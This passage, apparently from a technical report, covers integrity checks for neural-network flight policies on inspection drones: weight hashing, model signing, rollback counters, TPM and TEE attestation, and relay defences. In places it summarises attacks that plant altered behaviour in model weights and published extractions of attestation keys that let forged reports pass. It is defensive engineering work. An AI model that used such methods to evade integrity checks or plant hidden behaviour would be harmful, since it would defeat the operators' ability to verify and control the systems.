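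An attacker may well need to alter only one block. Liu and Tsai changed one row of a language model's weights, the row representing the word "hot", and made the model choose "hot" as the opposite of "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. The launch decision should therefore rest on a check of all 512 blocks, though random checks are a reasonable way to look for failing storage.

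#### The authenticated-encryption check

Spina and colleagues recommend using authenticated encryption to avoid a separate hash of the weights at start-up. The publisher encrypts the weights with a secret key, which also produces a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and on every byte of the file. A server can withhold the key until the drone passes attestation. Once the drone has the key, it decrypts the weights, recomputes the tag, and rejects the file if the tags differ. The drone has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check needs no second pass over the file.

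They call the assurance equivalent to hashing, but that is true only against an attacker without the key. Anyone with the key, including a dishonest operator who extracts it from one of its own drones, can encrypt different weights and produce a valid tag for them. In AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, someone with the key can also construct a second file with the same tag, so the tag cannot replace a hash as the version's identifier.

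Spina and colleagues also say that the system should record the resulting digest as evidence. This should be compulsory when two operators don't fully trust each other. The drone can compute a SHA-256 hash or a Merkle root of the decrypted weights as it goes, and the server can compare it with the manifest. Kliukovkin's timings suggest that this will add little time wherever storage is slower than hashing.

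### From build to published reference values

A release begins with a reproducible build, in which two parties who compile the same source code in the same recorded environment get identical files. The second operator can then rebuild the drones' ordinary software and compare hashes without trusting the first operator's build server. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one edition of Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible.

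Repeating training bit for bit is rarely practical, so the process usually takes the trained weights as a fixed input. Repeating the quantisation is more feasible, but publishers seldom provide the information needed. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular collections of quantised language models and found none that recorded the build environment. They then tried to recreate files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the main 4-bit format. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched on an x86 processor and five of eight on an Arm processor.

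The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. By default, three of four quantisation formats gave different results on the two kinds of processor. Turning the setting off made all four match and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%. Liu and Tsai could not recreate the calibration data, the statistics that guide the rounding of each weight, so a publisher has to supply that file and list its hash.

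The build system next writes a provenance record, a signed account of how it made the files. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record includes the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build depended on. Liu and Tsai note that SLSA allows the record to include calibration data and compiler settings but does not require them, so the drones' authorising body should require both.

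Testing comes after quantisation and uses the exact files in the manifest. Liu and Tsai describe attacks in which someone prepares a full-precision network that misbehaves only after quantisation. Repeating the quantisation would not expose the attack, because the step was performed correctly and the fault is in the original weights. Tests on the original network could also miss it. The test report should include the manifest's hash so that nobody can attach the results to a different version.

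The authorising body then reviews the test report, the provenance record and the changes since version 6. If it approves the policy, it signs a statement containing the manifest's hash, the version number, the permitted drone models and perhaps an expiry date. It should sign with a different key from the build system's, and protect that key separately, so that an intruder on the build server cannot approve a policy as well as build one.

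Finally, the authorising body publishes the reference values to both operators' servers, possibly through a public log so that each operator can confirm the other received the same list. It should do this before any drone installs version 7, since a server with an old list would reject the updated drones. When to withdraw version 6 is a safety decision, because immediate withdrawal grounds every drone still waiting for the update, while a grace period lets drones with the flaw fly for longer.

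### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

The authorising body can use an existing signature format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and a formal specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the bundle, with one signature over the whole list. The hashes form a plain list rather than a Merkle tree. By default the tool hashes each file whole, but it can also split large files into 1 GB pieces, which would give the drones' weights three hashes.

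The tool's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*, lists three ways to sign: with a private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, which is the default. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains the Sigstore method. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the file, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher then has no long-lived key to protect. But Kliukovkin notes that checking such a signature requires access to Sigstore's public services, and that isolated sites need keys or certificates instead. Drones that check signatures away from base also need keys or certificates.

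The format has no standard place yet for the conditions of use. In June 2025 its optional section for custom fields was not yet supported, and its developers planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, on adding details such as the model version and hardware. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved that September, is about making such records tamper-proof. For now, the authorising body can put the conditions in an ordinary file in the bundle, and the signature will cover it like any other file.

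*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes four SLSA levels, but these belong to the original 2021 scheme. Version 1.2, from 2025, has three levels for builds and a separate track for source code. A supplier who claims "SLSA level 4" is therefore using the old scale.

More publishers now sign their models, but automatic signature checks are less common. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, have adopted the OpenSSF format. A year later, Kliukovkin found that enforcement was still manual when servers downloaded models. He has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, and the proposal is under review.

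### Stopping version 6 from coming back

Kliukovkin points out that signing models does not prevent rollback, because someone who controls the storage can substitute an older model from the same publisher and its signature will pass. In his design, the checker also requires a particular model name and, where available, a version. The proposal leaves open how to enforce freshness beyond that.

A drone can block old versions by itself if it has a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. The manifest for version 7 includes the number 7. Before loading a policy, the drone compares the manifest's number with its counter and refuses the policy if its number is lower. Once version 7 has started and passed a self-test, the drone raises the counter to 7. Version 6 still has a valid signature, but the drone will no longer load it. If the drone raised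 the counter before the self-test and version 7 then failed to start, it could run neither version.

Unlike the server's list, the counter works without a radio link. But it doesn't help with a drone that has never run version 7. The three drones in the earlier example missed the update, so their counters would still be at 6 and only the server would catch them. The program that compares the numbers must also be part of the measured software, since an altered one could ignore the counter.

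The counter also blocks rollbacks that operators want in an emergency. Suppose version 7 steers badly in heavy rain, and the operators would rather return to version 6 for a week despite its known flaw. Every drone that has run version 7 will reject version 6. A command to lower the counter would solve this, but it would also give an attacker a way to restore any old version.

The safer method is to release the version 6 files again under a new manifest, numbered 8. If the drones still have the old weights in storage, each needs to receive only the small manifest. The authorising body must still approve and sign it, and the drones must stay on the ground or fly with version 7 until it arrives. The corrected policy must then be numbered 9. Signing an emergency manifest in advance would save time, but anyone who stole it could use it to reinstall the flaw.

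Many returns to an older version are unrelated to security, for example when a new release drains the battery faster. To allow these, the authorising body can give each manifest a second number, raise that number only when it withdraws a version as unsafe, and tie the counter to it. Drones can then move freely between versions with no known flaw. This would not have helped with version 6, which the authorising body withdrew because of such a flaw.

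### Policies that change in use

A fixed hash works only if the weights stay the same after release. If a drone fine-tuned its network, training it a little further to suit the light at each site, the first adjustment would change the hash, and the server would reject the drone as if an intruder had altered the weights.

The most cautious answer is to authorise each result as a new version. The drone trains on the ground after a flight and sends the changed weights to base. The authorising body tests them and signs a new manifest, and the drone uses the old weights until then. The drone may need to send only part of the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning often changes only some of the weights, and argues for measuring and signing the changes while keeping a cryptographic link to the original. Gan and Ghodsi's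 system can compute a separate hash for each layer of a network, which would identify the layers that had changed. In the drones' Merkle tree, a change confined to one block requires recomputing only that block's hash and the nine above it.

Testing takes the most resources of any step in authorising a policy version. If all 40 drones in a fleet learn separately, the authorising body has 40 policies to test after every round of learning. It could instead pool the drones' data and train one update for the whole fleet, leaving only one policy to test each round.

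A second approach is to attest the update procedure. The manifest fixes the starting weights, the training program and the permitted sources of data. After each update, the drone reports the hashes of the old weights, the program, the data and the new weights. The server can then accept weights it has never seen if an unbroken chain of these reports leads back to version 7. The training program has to run where the drone's other software cannot interfere with it.

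This shows how the drone arrived at its weights, but not whether those weights are good. Someone who knows where the drones fly could arrange misleading scenes for them to learn from, and every report would still be correct. Repeating the training at base may not settle a dispute. If a single compiler setting can change the result of quantisation, a much longer training run on different hardware could easily produce different weights.

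The third approach is to bound the changes, for example by freezing most layers and limiting how much any weight in the other layers may change. The server can check the frozen layers by their hashes. The limit on the other layers provides much less assurance, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In Liu and Tsai's attack on a single word, no weight changed by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights around it.

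A fixed rule set is more dependable than a limit on weights because it applies regardless of what the network computes. A poorly trained network can still fly badly within the rules, so the network still needs testing.

For these drones, it is probably best to authorise each result, with one pooled update for the fleet and no learning in flight. Attesting the procedure makes more sense for a platform that has to adapt faster than anyone can test it, and only under a strict set of rules.

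A software agent's behaviour can change without any training when the documents it consults change. Spina and colleagues put a signed list of permitted data sources in the reference values and monitor the agent for connections to any other source. An approved source can still supply new and misleading text. They leave the detection of gradual changes in a model's output to outside monitoring tools, and plan to define a format for those tools' reports in a later revision.

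## Choosing the hardware and measuring the software

The manifest lists the hashes that the server at base should expect from version 7. Each drone must produce those hashes in a way that tampered software cannot fake. This requires an unbroken chain of measurements, from the first code that runs up to the weights, and a root of trust that accumulates the measurements and signs them.

### The extend rule

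A root of trust has little memory, so it does not store a separate entry for every file. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that the Trusted Computing Group specified for PCs, has a small set of registers that each hold one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement:

$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

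Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Suppose a drone must record only three things, and the register starts at *R*₀, 32 zero bytes.

1. The read-only boot program hashes the bootloader to get *m*₁. The register becomes *R*₁ = *H*(*R*₀ ‖ *m*₁).
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel to get *m*₂. The register becomes *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂).
3. The kernel hashes the policy files to get *m*₃. The register becomes *R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ ‖ *m*₃).

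The server has the three reference values, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the *R*₃ in the drone's signed report.

Suppose an intruder has replaced the kernel. The bootloader hashed the replacement before running it, so the register already holds a different value, *R*₂′. The replacement kernel can submit the correct *m*₃ whatever policy it loads, but *H*(*R*₂′ ‖ *m*₃) is not *R*₃. To produce *R*₃, it would need an *x* such that *H*(*R*₂′ ‖ *x*) = *R*₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the drone clears the register, but the bootloader then measures the replacement kernel again.

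The register's final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their contents. The drone keeps a log of the individual measurements so that the server can find out which stage was wrong. The drone can keep this log in ordinary storage, because the value computed from an edited log would not match the signed register.

AMD SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it, uses a more detailed version of the rule. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that the processor extends a running digest once for each page of the machine's initial memory. It hashes the page's address, type and permissions along with its contents, so the same code at a different address produces a different digest.

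### Measuring from the bottom up

The extend rule preserves the order of measurement, but a designer has to choose a good order in the first place. Copland is a language for writing that choice down precisely enough for software to analyse. For the inspection drones, a very simple Copland request would be:

```
base: @drone [ (hash drone weights) -> ! ]
```

The base sends the drone a request to run a hashing program on the drone's stored weights and then sign the result. The arrow shows the order of the steps, and the exclamation mark stands for signing.

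In *Design and Formal Verification of a Copland-based Attestation Protocol*, Petz, Jurgensen and Alexander (2021) applied Copland to an unmanned aircraft that takes its waypoints from a ground station. The aircraft could not tell a genuine ground station from a compromised one, so they made the ground station the attester and the aircraft the verifier, the reverse of the arrangement for the inspection drones. A filter on the aircraft drops commands from any ground station that has not passed attestation.

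The ground station's flight planner runs on Linux inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel mathematically proven to keep its components apart. One measuring program runs inside Linux, and another runs outside it on seL4, where a corrupted Linux cannot interfere. The outer program reads the boot image first, then checks the Linux kernel and the inner program. The inner program checks the flight planner and its surroundings only after that.

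A search tool looked for every way an adversary could corrupt the planner without detection, and found 74. In one, the adversary corrupts the inner program just after its check, uses it to report that the planner's corrupted surroundings are clean, and then repairs it. After Petz and colleagues added assumptions about the architecture, two attacks remained. In both, the adversary acts after the last measurement and before anyone uses the planner's output.

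The whole reduction comes from the assumptions, since the order of measurement was the same throughout. Petz and colleagues assumed that nobody can corrupt the boot image, that the inner program is vulnerable only through the kernel, and that nobody corrupts the kernel. They concede that attacks on running kernels are feasible, and rely on the kernel check to cover the short time that the remaining measurements take. They also assumed that some hardware would supply evidence of the correct boot image, but did not build that part.

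*Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) proves the general result behind this order. If a system measures its lower layers before the layers that depend on them, and bundles the evidence properly, an adversary can escape detection only through a recent corruption, made in the short time after the lower layer's check, or a deep one, made further down towards the root of trust.

The inspection drones should therefore measure the boot image first, then the kernel, then the program that does the hashing, and finally the rule set and weights.

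### Processors that nobody measures

A drone often contains several processors. In a common arrangement, one computer runs the neural network and sends steering commands to a separate flight controller, which drives the motors. If nothing measures the flight controller's firmware, the main computer's evidence can match version 7 while an altered controller ignores the height limit.

An accelerator, such as a GPU or a dedicated neural-network processor, can leave a similar gap when its firmware is unmeasured, even if the main processor hashes the weights correctly before sending them over. Hashing the weights on the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi do, does not close this gap, because altered GPU firmware could return the expected hash.

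The chain may also stop too early. According to Asad and colleagues, the digest in a typical SEV-SNP launch covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state. It leaves out disks mounted later and anything the machine downloads, so a 2 GiB weight file on such a disk would not affect the digest.

Intel's equivalent, TDX, has extra registers for this purpose. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) notes that TDX software can extend these registers after launch, while SEV-SNP has only its launch digest. On SEV-SNP, the software can instead hash the policy and put the result in the report's 64-byte user data field. The launch digest must then cover the program that does the hashing, or an intruder could substitute one that always supplies the expected hash.

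A flight controller can be brought into the chain in two main ways. The main computer can hash the controller's firmware and load it at every start, provided the controller cannot keep running an older copy. Alternatively, the controller can have its own attestation key and send its own evidence. In both cases, the manifest must list the firmware of every processor that can affect the drone's movement. If neither method is possible, the operators should record the controller as unmeasured and inspect it by hand.

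### Six kinds of root of trust

| Root of trust | What it measures | Where the attestation key lives | Cost to a small platform | Attackers it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate TPM | Whatever the boot software sends it | In its own chip | An extra chip and some delay | Remote intruders; it also slows someone who opens the casing |
| Firmware TPM | The same | In a protected part of the main processor | No extra chip | Remote intruders, if the firmware has no serious flaw |
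| DICE | The first changeable code; each layer can then measure the next | The device derives it at start-up from a secret in the chip | Very little; it suits microcontrollers | Intruders who replace firmware |
| Arm TrustZone | Nothing by itself; the maker's software must do it | Typically in storage reserved for the protected side | No extra chip, but considerable software work | Intruders confined to the ordinary side |
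| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's initial contents; TDX also records later additions | TDX: protected software in main memory. SEV-SNP: a separate processor on the same chip | A server processor | Dishonest administrators who use only software |
| Attesting GPU | The GPU's own firmware and settings | In the GPU | A GPU with this feature, often a data-centre model | Intruders who alter GPU firmware |

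A TPM does not measure software itself, so it relies on the first code that runs to report measurements accurately. The chip's maker installs an endorsement key, which identifies the chip, and the TPM creates attestation keys that trace back to it. Signing is slow. *TEE Anchor* quotes measurements by Rezabek and colleagues of about 550 milliseconds for a report from a separate TPM and 300 for a virtual one, though a half-second delay is not a problem before a 45-minute mission. In *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) list the TPM's need for fairly powerful host hardware as a main disadvantage. That would matter for a battery-powered sensor, but a drone that runs a 2 GiB network already has a capable computer.

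A firmware TPM accepts the same commands but runs as a program in a protected part of the main processor, so its security depends on prompt updates. In 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reported a flaw in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code that could let an intruder with administrator rights falsify attestation keys. AMD supplies the fix as firmware to computer makers, who must pass it on. If a drone maker is slow with updates, the operator would remain exposed to the remote intruder that a TPM should stop.

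DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) needs little hardware. At start-up, the chip derives a new secret from its own secret and the hash of the first changeable code, then hides the original secret until the next restart. The attestation key comes from the new secret, so altering that code produces a different key, which the server does not recognise. A legitimate update to the code also changes the key, so someone has to certify the new one.

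Researchers have proposed other designs for small devices. Sfyrakis and Gross describe SMART, which puts the measuring code in read-only memory. Malware cannot change the code there, but the manufacturer cannot update it or its key either. TrustLite allows updates, but its programs can attest only to other programs on the same device.

TrustZone splits an Arm processor into an ordinary side and a protected side. This provides isolation, but a product with TrustZone may have no attestation unless its maker wrote the measuring software and installed a certified key. The isolation can also fail. *SGX.fail* lists TrustZone among the many kinds of TEE that researchers have attacked.

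### What a drone can carry

Server-class TEEs are the easiest to rule out for a small drone. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run TDX or the older SGX. This argument is weaker for a driverless lorry, which has more room and power. Arm's equivalent, CCA, might suit smaller machines, but *TEE Anchor* tested it on an emulator in 2026 because no production hardware was available.

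This leaves DICE, TrustZone and the two kinds of TPM as the most likely candidates for the inspection drones. Whether a drone has a working one depends on its exact processor module, circuit board and firmware. For example, a module may support a firmware TPM that the drone maker never switched on.

Published experiments with aircraft software do not settle what will work in flight, because Petz and colleagues attested the ground station and *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) ran two widely used flight control programs, ArduPilot and PX4, on an emulated computer. In the 2025 paper, moving each program into a virtual machine on seL4, with the network software kept separate, added about 32 MB of memory. A program that checks incoming commands for attacks added another 14 MB. With both in place, average latency rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9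 milliseconds for PX4. The added memory is small for a drone with a 2 GiB policy, but latency on real hardware could be quite different. The paper calls its checking program an "attestor", so a buyer could easily assume that it measures the drone's software, when it only inspects messages.

The operators should ask the drone maker for current documentation on the exact parts, and look for answers to four questions:

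- Which root of trust is active in the delivered drone, and who certified its key?
- What is the last file in the measurement chain, and does the chain reach the weights and rule set?
- Which other processors can move the aircraft, and what evidence does each one produce?
- Can the owner switch off measurement or replace the first boot code?

A data sheet that lists "secure boot" answers none of these.

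### From AMD's root key to a signed report

The server at base can use a server-class TEE even if the drones cannot. The second operator has good reason to want one, because the server that passes or rejects drones is in the first operator's building. With SEV-SNP, the second operator can check which verifier software it loaded.

The chain starts with the AMD Root Key, which AMD keeps in dedicated security hardware. AMD uses this key to sign an intermediate key for each family of processors, and uses the intermediate key to certify a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) for each chip. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, signs the attestation report with the VCEK. Software on the main processor cannot read the Secure Processor's memory.

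The VCEK depends on a secret that AMD builds into the chip and on the firmware versions, so a firmware update that raises a version number also gives the chip a new key. Asad and colleagues divide the check into six steps, which the second operator would carry out as follows:

1. Receive the report.
2. Read the chip's identifier, processor type and firmware versions from it.
3. Fetch the matching certificates and the list of revoked ones from AMD.
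4. Follow the certificates from the root key to the VCEK. The operator must compare the root key with a copy it already holds, since an attacker on the network could supply a false root and a complete false chain beneath it.
5. Use the VCEK's public key to check the signature on the report.
6. Check the contents. The launch digest must match the approved verifier software, debugging must be off, and the firmware must be recent enough.

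Steps 1 to 5 show only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. A dishonest operator's own software would also pass them.

Asad and colleagues explicitly treat the host's administrator as an adversary in this design, but they trust AMD, and they trust whoever physically holds the machine not to attack the hardware. In a cloud data centre, the company that administers the server usually also holds it physically. If the server is in the first operator's building, the second operator has to trust the first not to open the case.

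### Keys that researchers have extracted

Researchers have shown how much depends on that trust. The table gives the results that produced usable attestation keys or the secret behind them.

| Result | Access and cost | Consequence | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical access; under $1,000 | False reports from apparently genuine SGX hardware | Intel: outside its threat model |
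| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access; under $1,000 | False reports for any software on SGX or TDX | Intel: outside its threat model |
| AMD seed extraction, May 2026 | Full control of the host's software; no physical access | False reports for any firmware version on first-generation SEV-SNP | AMD: no action necessary |

WireTap affected Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that extracting a key took 45 minutes or less. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running unprotected code.

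On 22 October 2025, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that WireTap and a related attack, Battering RAM, did not directly apply to newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both. They extracted keys from Intel machines whose official status was fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, within reach of hobbyists, whereas earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

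They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. A GPU report is therefore little use unless the verifier can tie it to the machine it is checking. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This leak is serious but less general than Intel's, because the keys belonged to the program and not to AMD's attestation system.

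Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and states that AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can repair the memory encryption in current chips. The manufacturers' position is consistent with their published threat models, but it means they do not claim to protect a buyer from whoever has physical possession of the machine.

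Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret seed behind the VCEK on EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack used only software, so an attacker with full control of the host could carry it out without physical access.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware from 2021 already blocks the first stage of the attack. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD answered that no action was necessary because it depends on the first. This is somewhat reassuring for an owner who keeps a machine's firmware up to date, but it does not help a remote verifier who suspects the owner, because Shen and Qin's attacker can reinstall older firmware, extract the seed, and then sign reports that claim the latest version.

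None of these three attacks was tested on a drone's computer, a separate TPM or a DICE chip, so they don't show whether such parts are secure. WireTap and TEE.fail depend on how server processors encrypt main memory, whereas a separate TPM keeps its key in its own chip. AMD lists an embedded version of the Milan processor as vulnerable to the first stage on old firmware, but Shen and Qin demonstrated the seed extraction only on a server model. They also cite earlier physical attacks on firmware TPMs in AMD's consumer processors. The operators need test results for the exact chip in their drones, preferably from an independent laboratory.

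### Why one stolen key is enough

The signature on a report shows that someone with the attestation key signed its contents, but not that the contents came from a register. A thief who has the key can copy the reference values for version 7, which the authorising body publishes, into a false report, add the server's latest nonce, and sign it. The false report then passes every check, whatever the drone is running.

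If the server accepts any chip that the manufacturer certified, an attacker can use a key stolen from any machine in the world with such a chip. Accepting only the 40 drones' own keys limits the damage from one stolen key to one drone.

A leak of AMD's seed is worse than a leak of a single key. Each firmware component has a security version number *v* from 0 to 255. To derive the key material for the first component, the chip starts from the seed and hashes it repeatedly, 255 − *v* times, so version 10 needs 245 hashes and version 11 needs 244. Someone who steals the version 10 value cannot reverse a hash to get the version 11 value, so an update normally stops the thief. But anyone who has the seed can calculate the value for every version, including future ones. Updates don't help in that case, and the operators have to stop accepting the chip.

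### Remedies that depend on a guarded building

Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several operators of shared TEE networks began checking where a machine is, or accepting only listed processors. Rezabek and colleagues propose to prove the location by combining a report from the TEE, backed by a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, with a report from a TPM in the same computer, backed by a certificate from the cloud provider. The verifier compares measurements that appear in both reports to confirm that they describe the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues treat the provider as a neutral third party, arguing that it would lose more in reputation and business by attacking its own customers' hardware than it could gain.

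*TEE Anchor* does not use a TPM. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation evidence. In tests on TDX and SGX, this added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members witness machines in person and add them by majority vote.

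All three schemes assume that an attacker cannot physically reach the machine, but the inspection drones leave their guarded building on every mission. If someone captures a drone, its certificate remains valid while they have it. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines from its threat model. It also matters which organisation certifies the drones. If each operator certifies its own, a dishonest operator will certify the ones it intends to open.

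Part of the idea still works for drones. If both operators sign the list of the 40 drones' chips, neither can add a drone without the other, and they can remove a lost drone quickly. They could also inspect and seal each drone in a shared hangar, then issue a certificate that expires after one mission. This would support the decision to launch, but not any claim about what happened to the drone once it was out of sight.

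The schemes suit the server at base much better, because it stays in one place. The operators could put it in a data centre that neither of them owns, on hardware newer than AMD's Milan generation, and require evidence of both its location and its software. The second operator would then depend on the data centre's physical security instead of the first operator's.

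## Running the attestation exchange and releasing keys

Each drone can now sign its measurements, and the server at base holds the reference values for version 7. The exchange between them takes a few seconds. Most of its weaknesses come from missing checks, which a developer can leave out without noticing because a healthy drone passes with or without them.

### One drone before take-off

The server starts by sending a nonce, typically 32 random bytes. It must record the nonce, accept it only once, and discard it after a minute or so. The nonce must also be unpredictable, which rules out a counter or the current time even though neither repeats. An operator who can predict Tuesday's nonce can have a drone sign the answer on Monday, while it holds version 7, then install version 6 and send the stored answer on Tuesday.

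The drone then collects its measurements, which may date from a restart three weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that such values are still correct. With a TPM, the server can check for itself by ordering a restart and confirming that the restart count in the chip's signed reports has gone up. If the server skips the restart, malware that entered the drone's memory last week can stay there during the flight and never appear in the report.

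Next, the root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce. A TPM can hold many keys, so the server has to confirm that the signing key is "restricted", meaning the chip will not use it to sign a report written by outside software. If the server accepts an unrestricted key from the same chip, an intruder can write a false report and have a genuine TPM sign it.

When the report arrives, the server follows the certificates up to a key it already trusts. Birkholz and colleagues require it to validate the whole path and check whether any certificate in it has been revoked. The revocation check is the most vulnerable step because it needs a current list from the issuer. An administrator may configure the server to continue when it can't fetch that list, in which case a stolen drone would still pass even if its certificate had been revoked.

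If the server checks each file's hash against the reference values separately, it can accept a combination of files that nobody tested or approved. Suppose the authorising body allows both version 6 and version 7 to fly for a week. A server that checks the weights against two acceptable hashes, and the rule set against two more, will also accept version 6's weights with version 7's rule set. To prevent this, the server should check the manifest's hash first and then require every file to match that one manifest.

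The server now signs its result, which should specify the drone, the policy version, the appraisal rules, and the times of issue and expiry. The launch system should check all five as well as the signature. If the result contained only the word "pass", someone could present it for a different drone, or a month later.

The launch system must also be able to block take-off. If a failed check only shows a red light on the flight manager's screen, a hurried crew can ignore it.

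### Nonces, timestamps and counters

A nonce is one of four common ways to establish freshness, and each has different requirements.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A message in each direction for every report | Useless while the link is down |
| Timestamp | A trustworthy clock on the drone, in step with the server's | Anyone who can set the clock can misdate a report |
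| Counter | A number on the drone that only rises, and a server that remembers the last one | It gives the order of reports but not their age |
| Epoch identifier | A distributor that regularly broadcasts a new value for every report to include | Anyone who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence look current |

Before take-off the link is good, so the nonce is the best choice. With a nonce, the server doesn't need to rely on the drone's clock. A drone often takes its time from GPS, and someone who can fake the GPS signal may be able to shift the time as well. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on one outside their protection.

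They suggest combining nonces and timestamps for a platform with an isolated but unsynchronised clock. The server uses one nonce exchange to work out the difference between its clock and the drone's, and the drone then sends timestamped reports without waiting for a challenge.

In the framework by Spina and colleagues, each machine numbers its reports, and the receiver rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it saw. An attacker therefore cannot send report 811 twice, but could still hold back report 812 for ten minutes and then deliver it, since 812 is still the next number. To guard against such delays, the framework also puts a timestamp in each signed report.

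A restart sets the counter back, which creates another opening. If the server simply accepted the lower numbers, an attacker could send low-numbered reports from an earlier session. Spina and colleagues avoid this by treating every restart as a new session, in which the machine has to attest from the beginning and earns no trust from the session before. (They call their counter an "epoch ID", which is confusing, because Birkholz and colleagues use that name for the broadcast values in the last row of the table.)

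### Relayed evidence and the session key

A signature and a nonce together show that drone 12 just produced a report, but not that drone 12 is at the other end of the connection.

Suppose someone in the first operator's workshop connects to the server from a laptop and claims to be drone 12. The server sends its nonce. The laptop forwards it to the real drone 12, which is on the bench with version 7 loaded, and passes the drone's genuine report back. The server could use its list of 40 keys to reject a report from a different drone, but this report has the expected key, so it passes every check so far. The laptop then receives whatever the server next sends to drone 12.

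The defence is to put a commitment to the connection's public key inside the evidence. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which a party can prove that it holds the private key matching a particular public key. The drone creates such a key pair in its protected software and asks the root of trust to include this value in the signed report:

$$\text{user data} = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{session public key})$$

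The server repeats the calculation with the nonce it sent and the public key it saw in the handshake. If the laptop used its own key pair in the handshake, the values differ. The laptop can't use the drone's public key instead, because it would need the drone's private key to complete the handshake.

Spina and colleagues set out this defence in seven points, TB-1 to TB-7, the first six of which are requirements. TB-1 covers the commitment itself and TB-2 covers freshness. TB-3 requires the party checking the evidence to compare the two keys and end the session if they differ. TB-4 recommends that this party accept only the same certificate from the other side until the session closes. TB-7 suggests a way to request the machine's current status later. The framework is designed for a user connecting to a cloud service, but at the drones' base the server does the checking, so a drone has to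 present its own certificate even when it opened the connection.

TB-5 and TB-6 only require disclosure, but they cover the places where the defence is most likely to fail. TB-5 requires the supplier to state how the machine protects the session's private key. If the key sits in ordinary memory, an intruder on drone 12 can copy it to the laptop, and the comparison then succeeds. A related weakness is that a TPM signs whatever user data it receives, so an intruder with permission to request reports could submit the hash of the laptop's key. Only the measured attestation program should have that permission.

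TB-6 concerns when the evidence is sent. Some products send it during the TLS handshake, and others send it afterwards. Spina and colleagues report that a working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has formally proved that certain designs of the first type are open to relay attacks and that sending the evidence after the handshake is secure. For a new system, sending it afterwards is the easy choice.

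#### Gateways that decrypt the traffic

Many networks have a gateway that ends the encrypted session, inspects the traffic and opens a new session to the real destination. Web firewalls and some load balancers work this way. If the drones' base has such a gateway, the server's session ends there, so the server sees the gateway's public key. The evidence contains the drone's key, so the comparison will fail even if the drone is healthy.

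Spina and colleagues call this a fundamental constraint and expect it to affect most real deployments. An engineer who finds that all 40 drones fail the comparison may disable it, which makes the relay attack possible again while every other check still passes.

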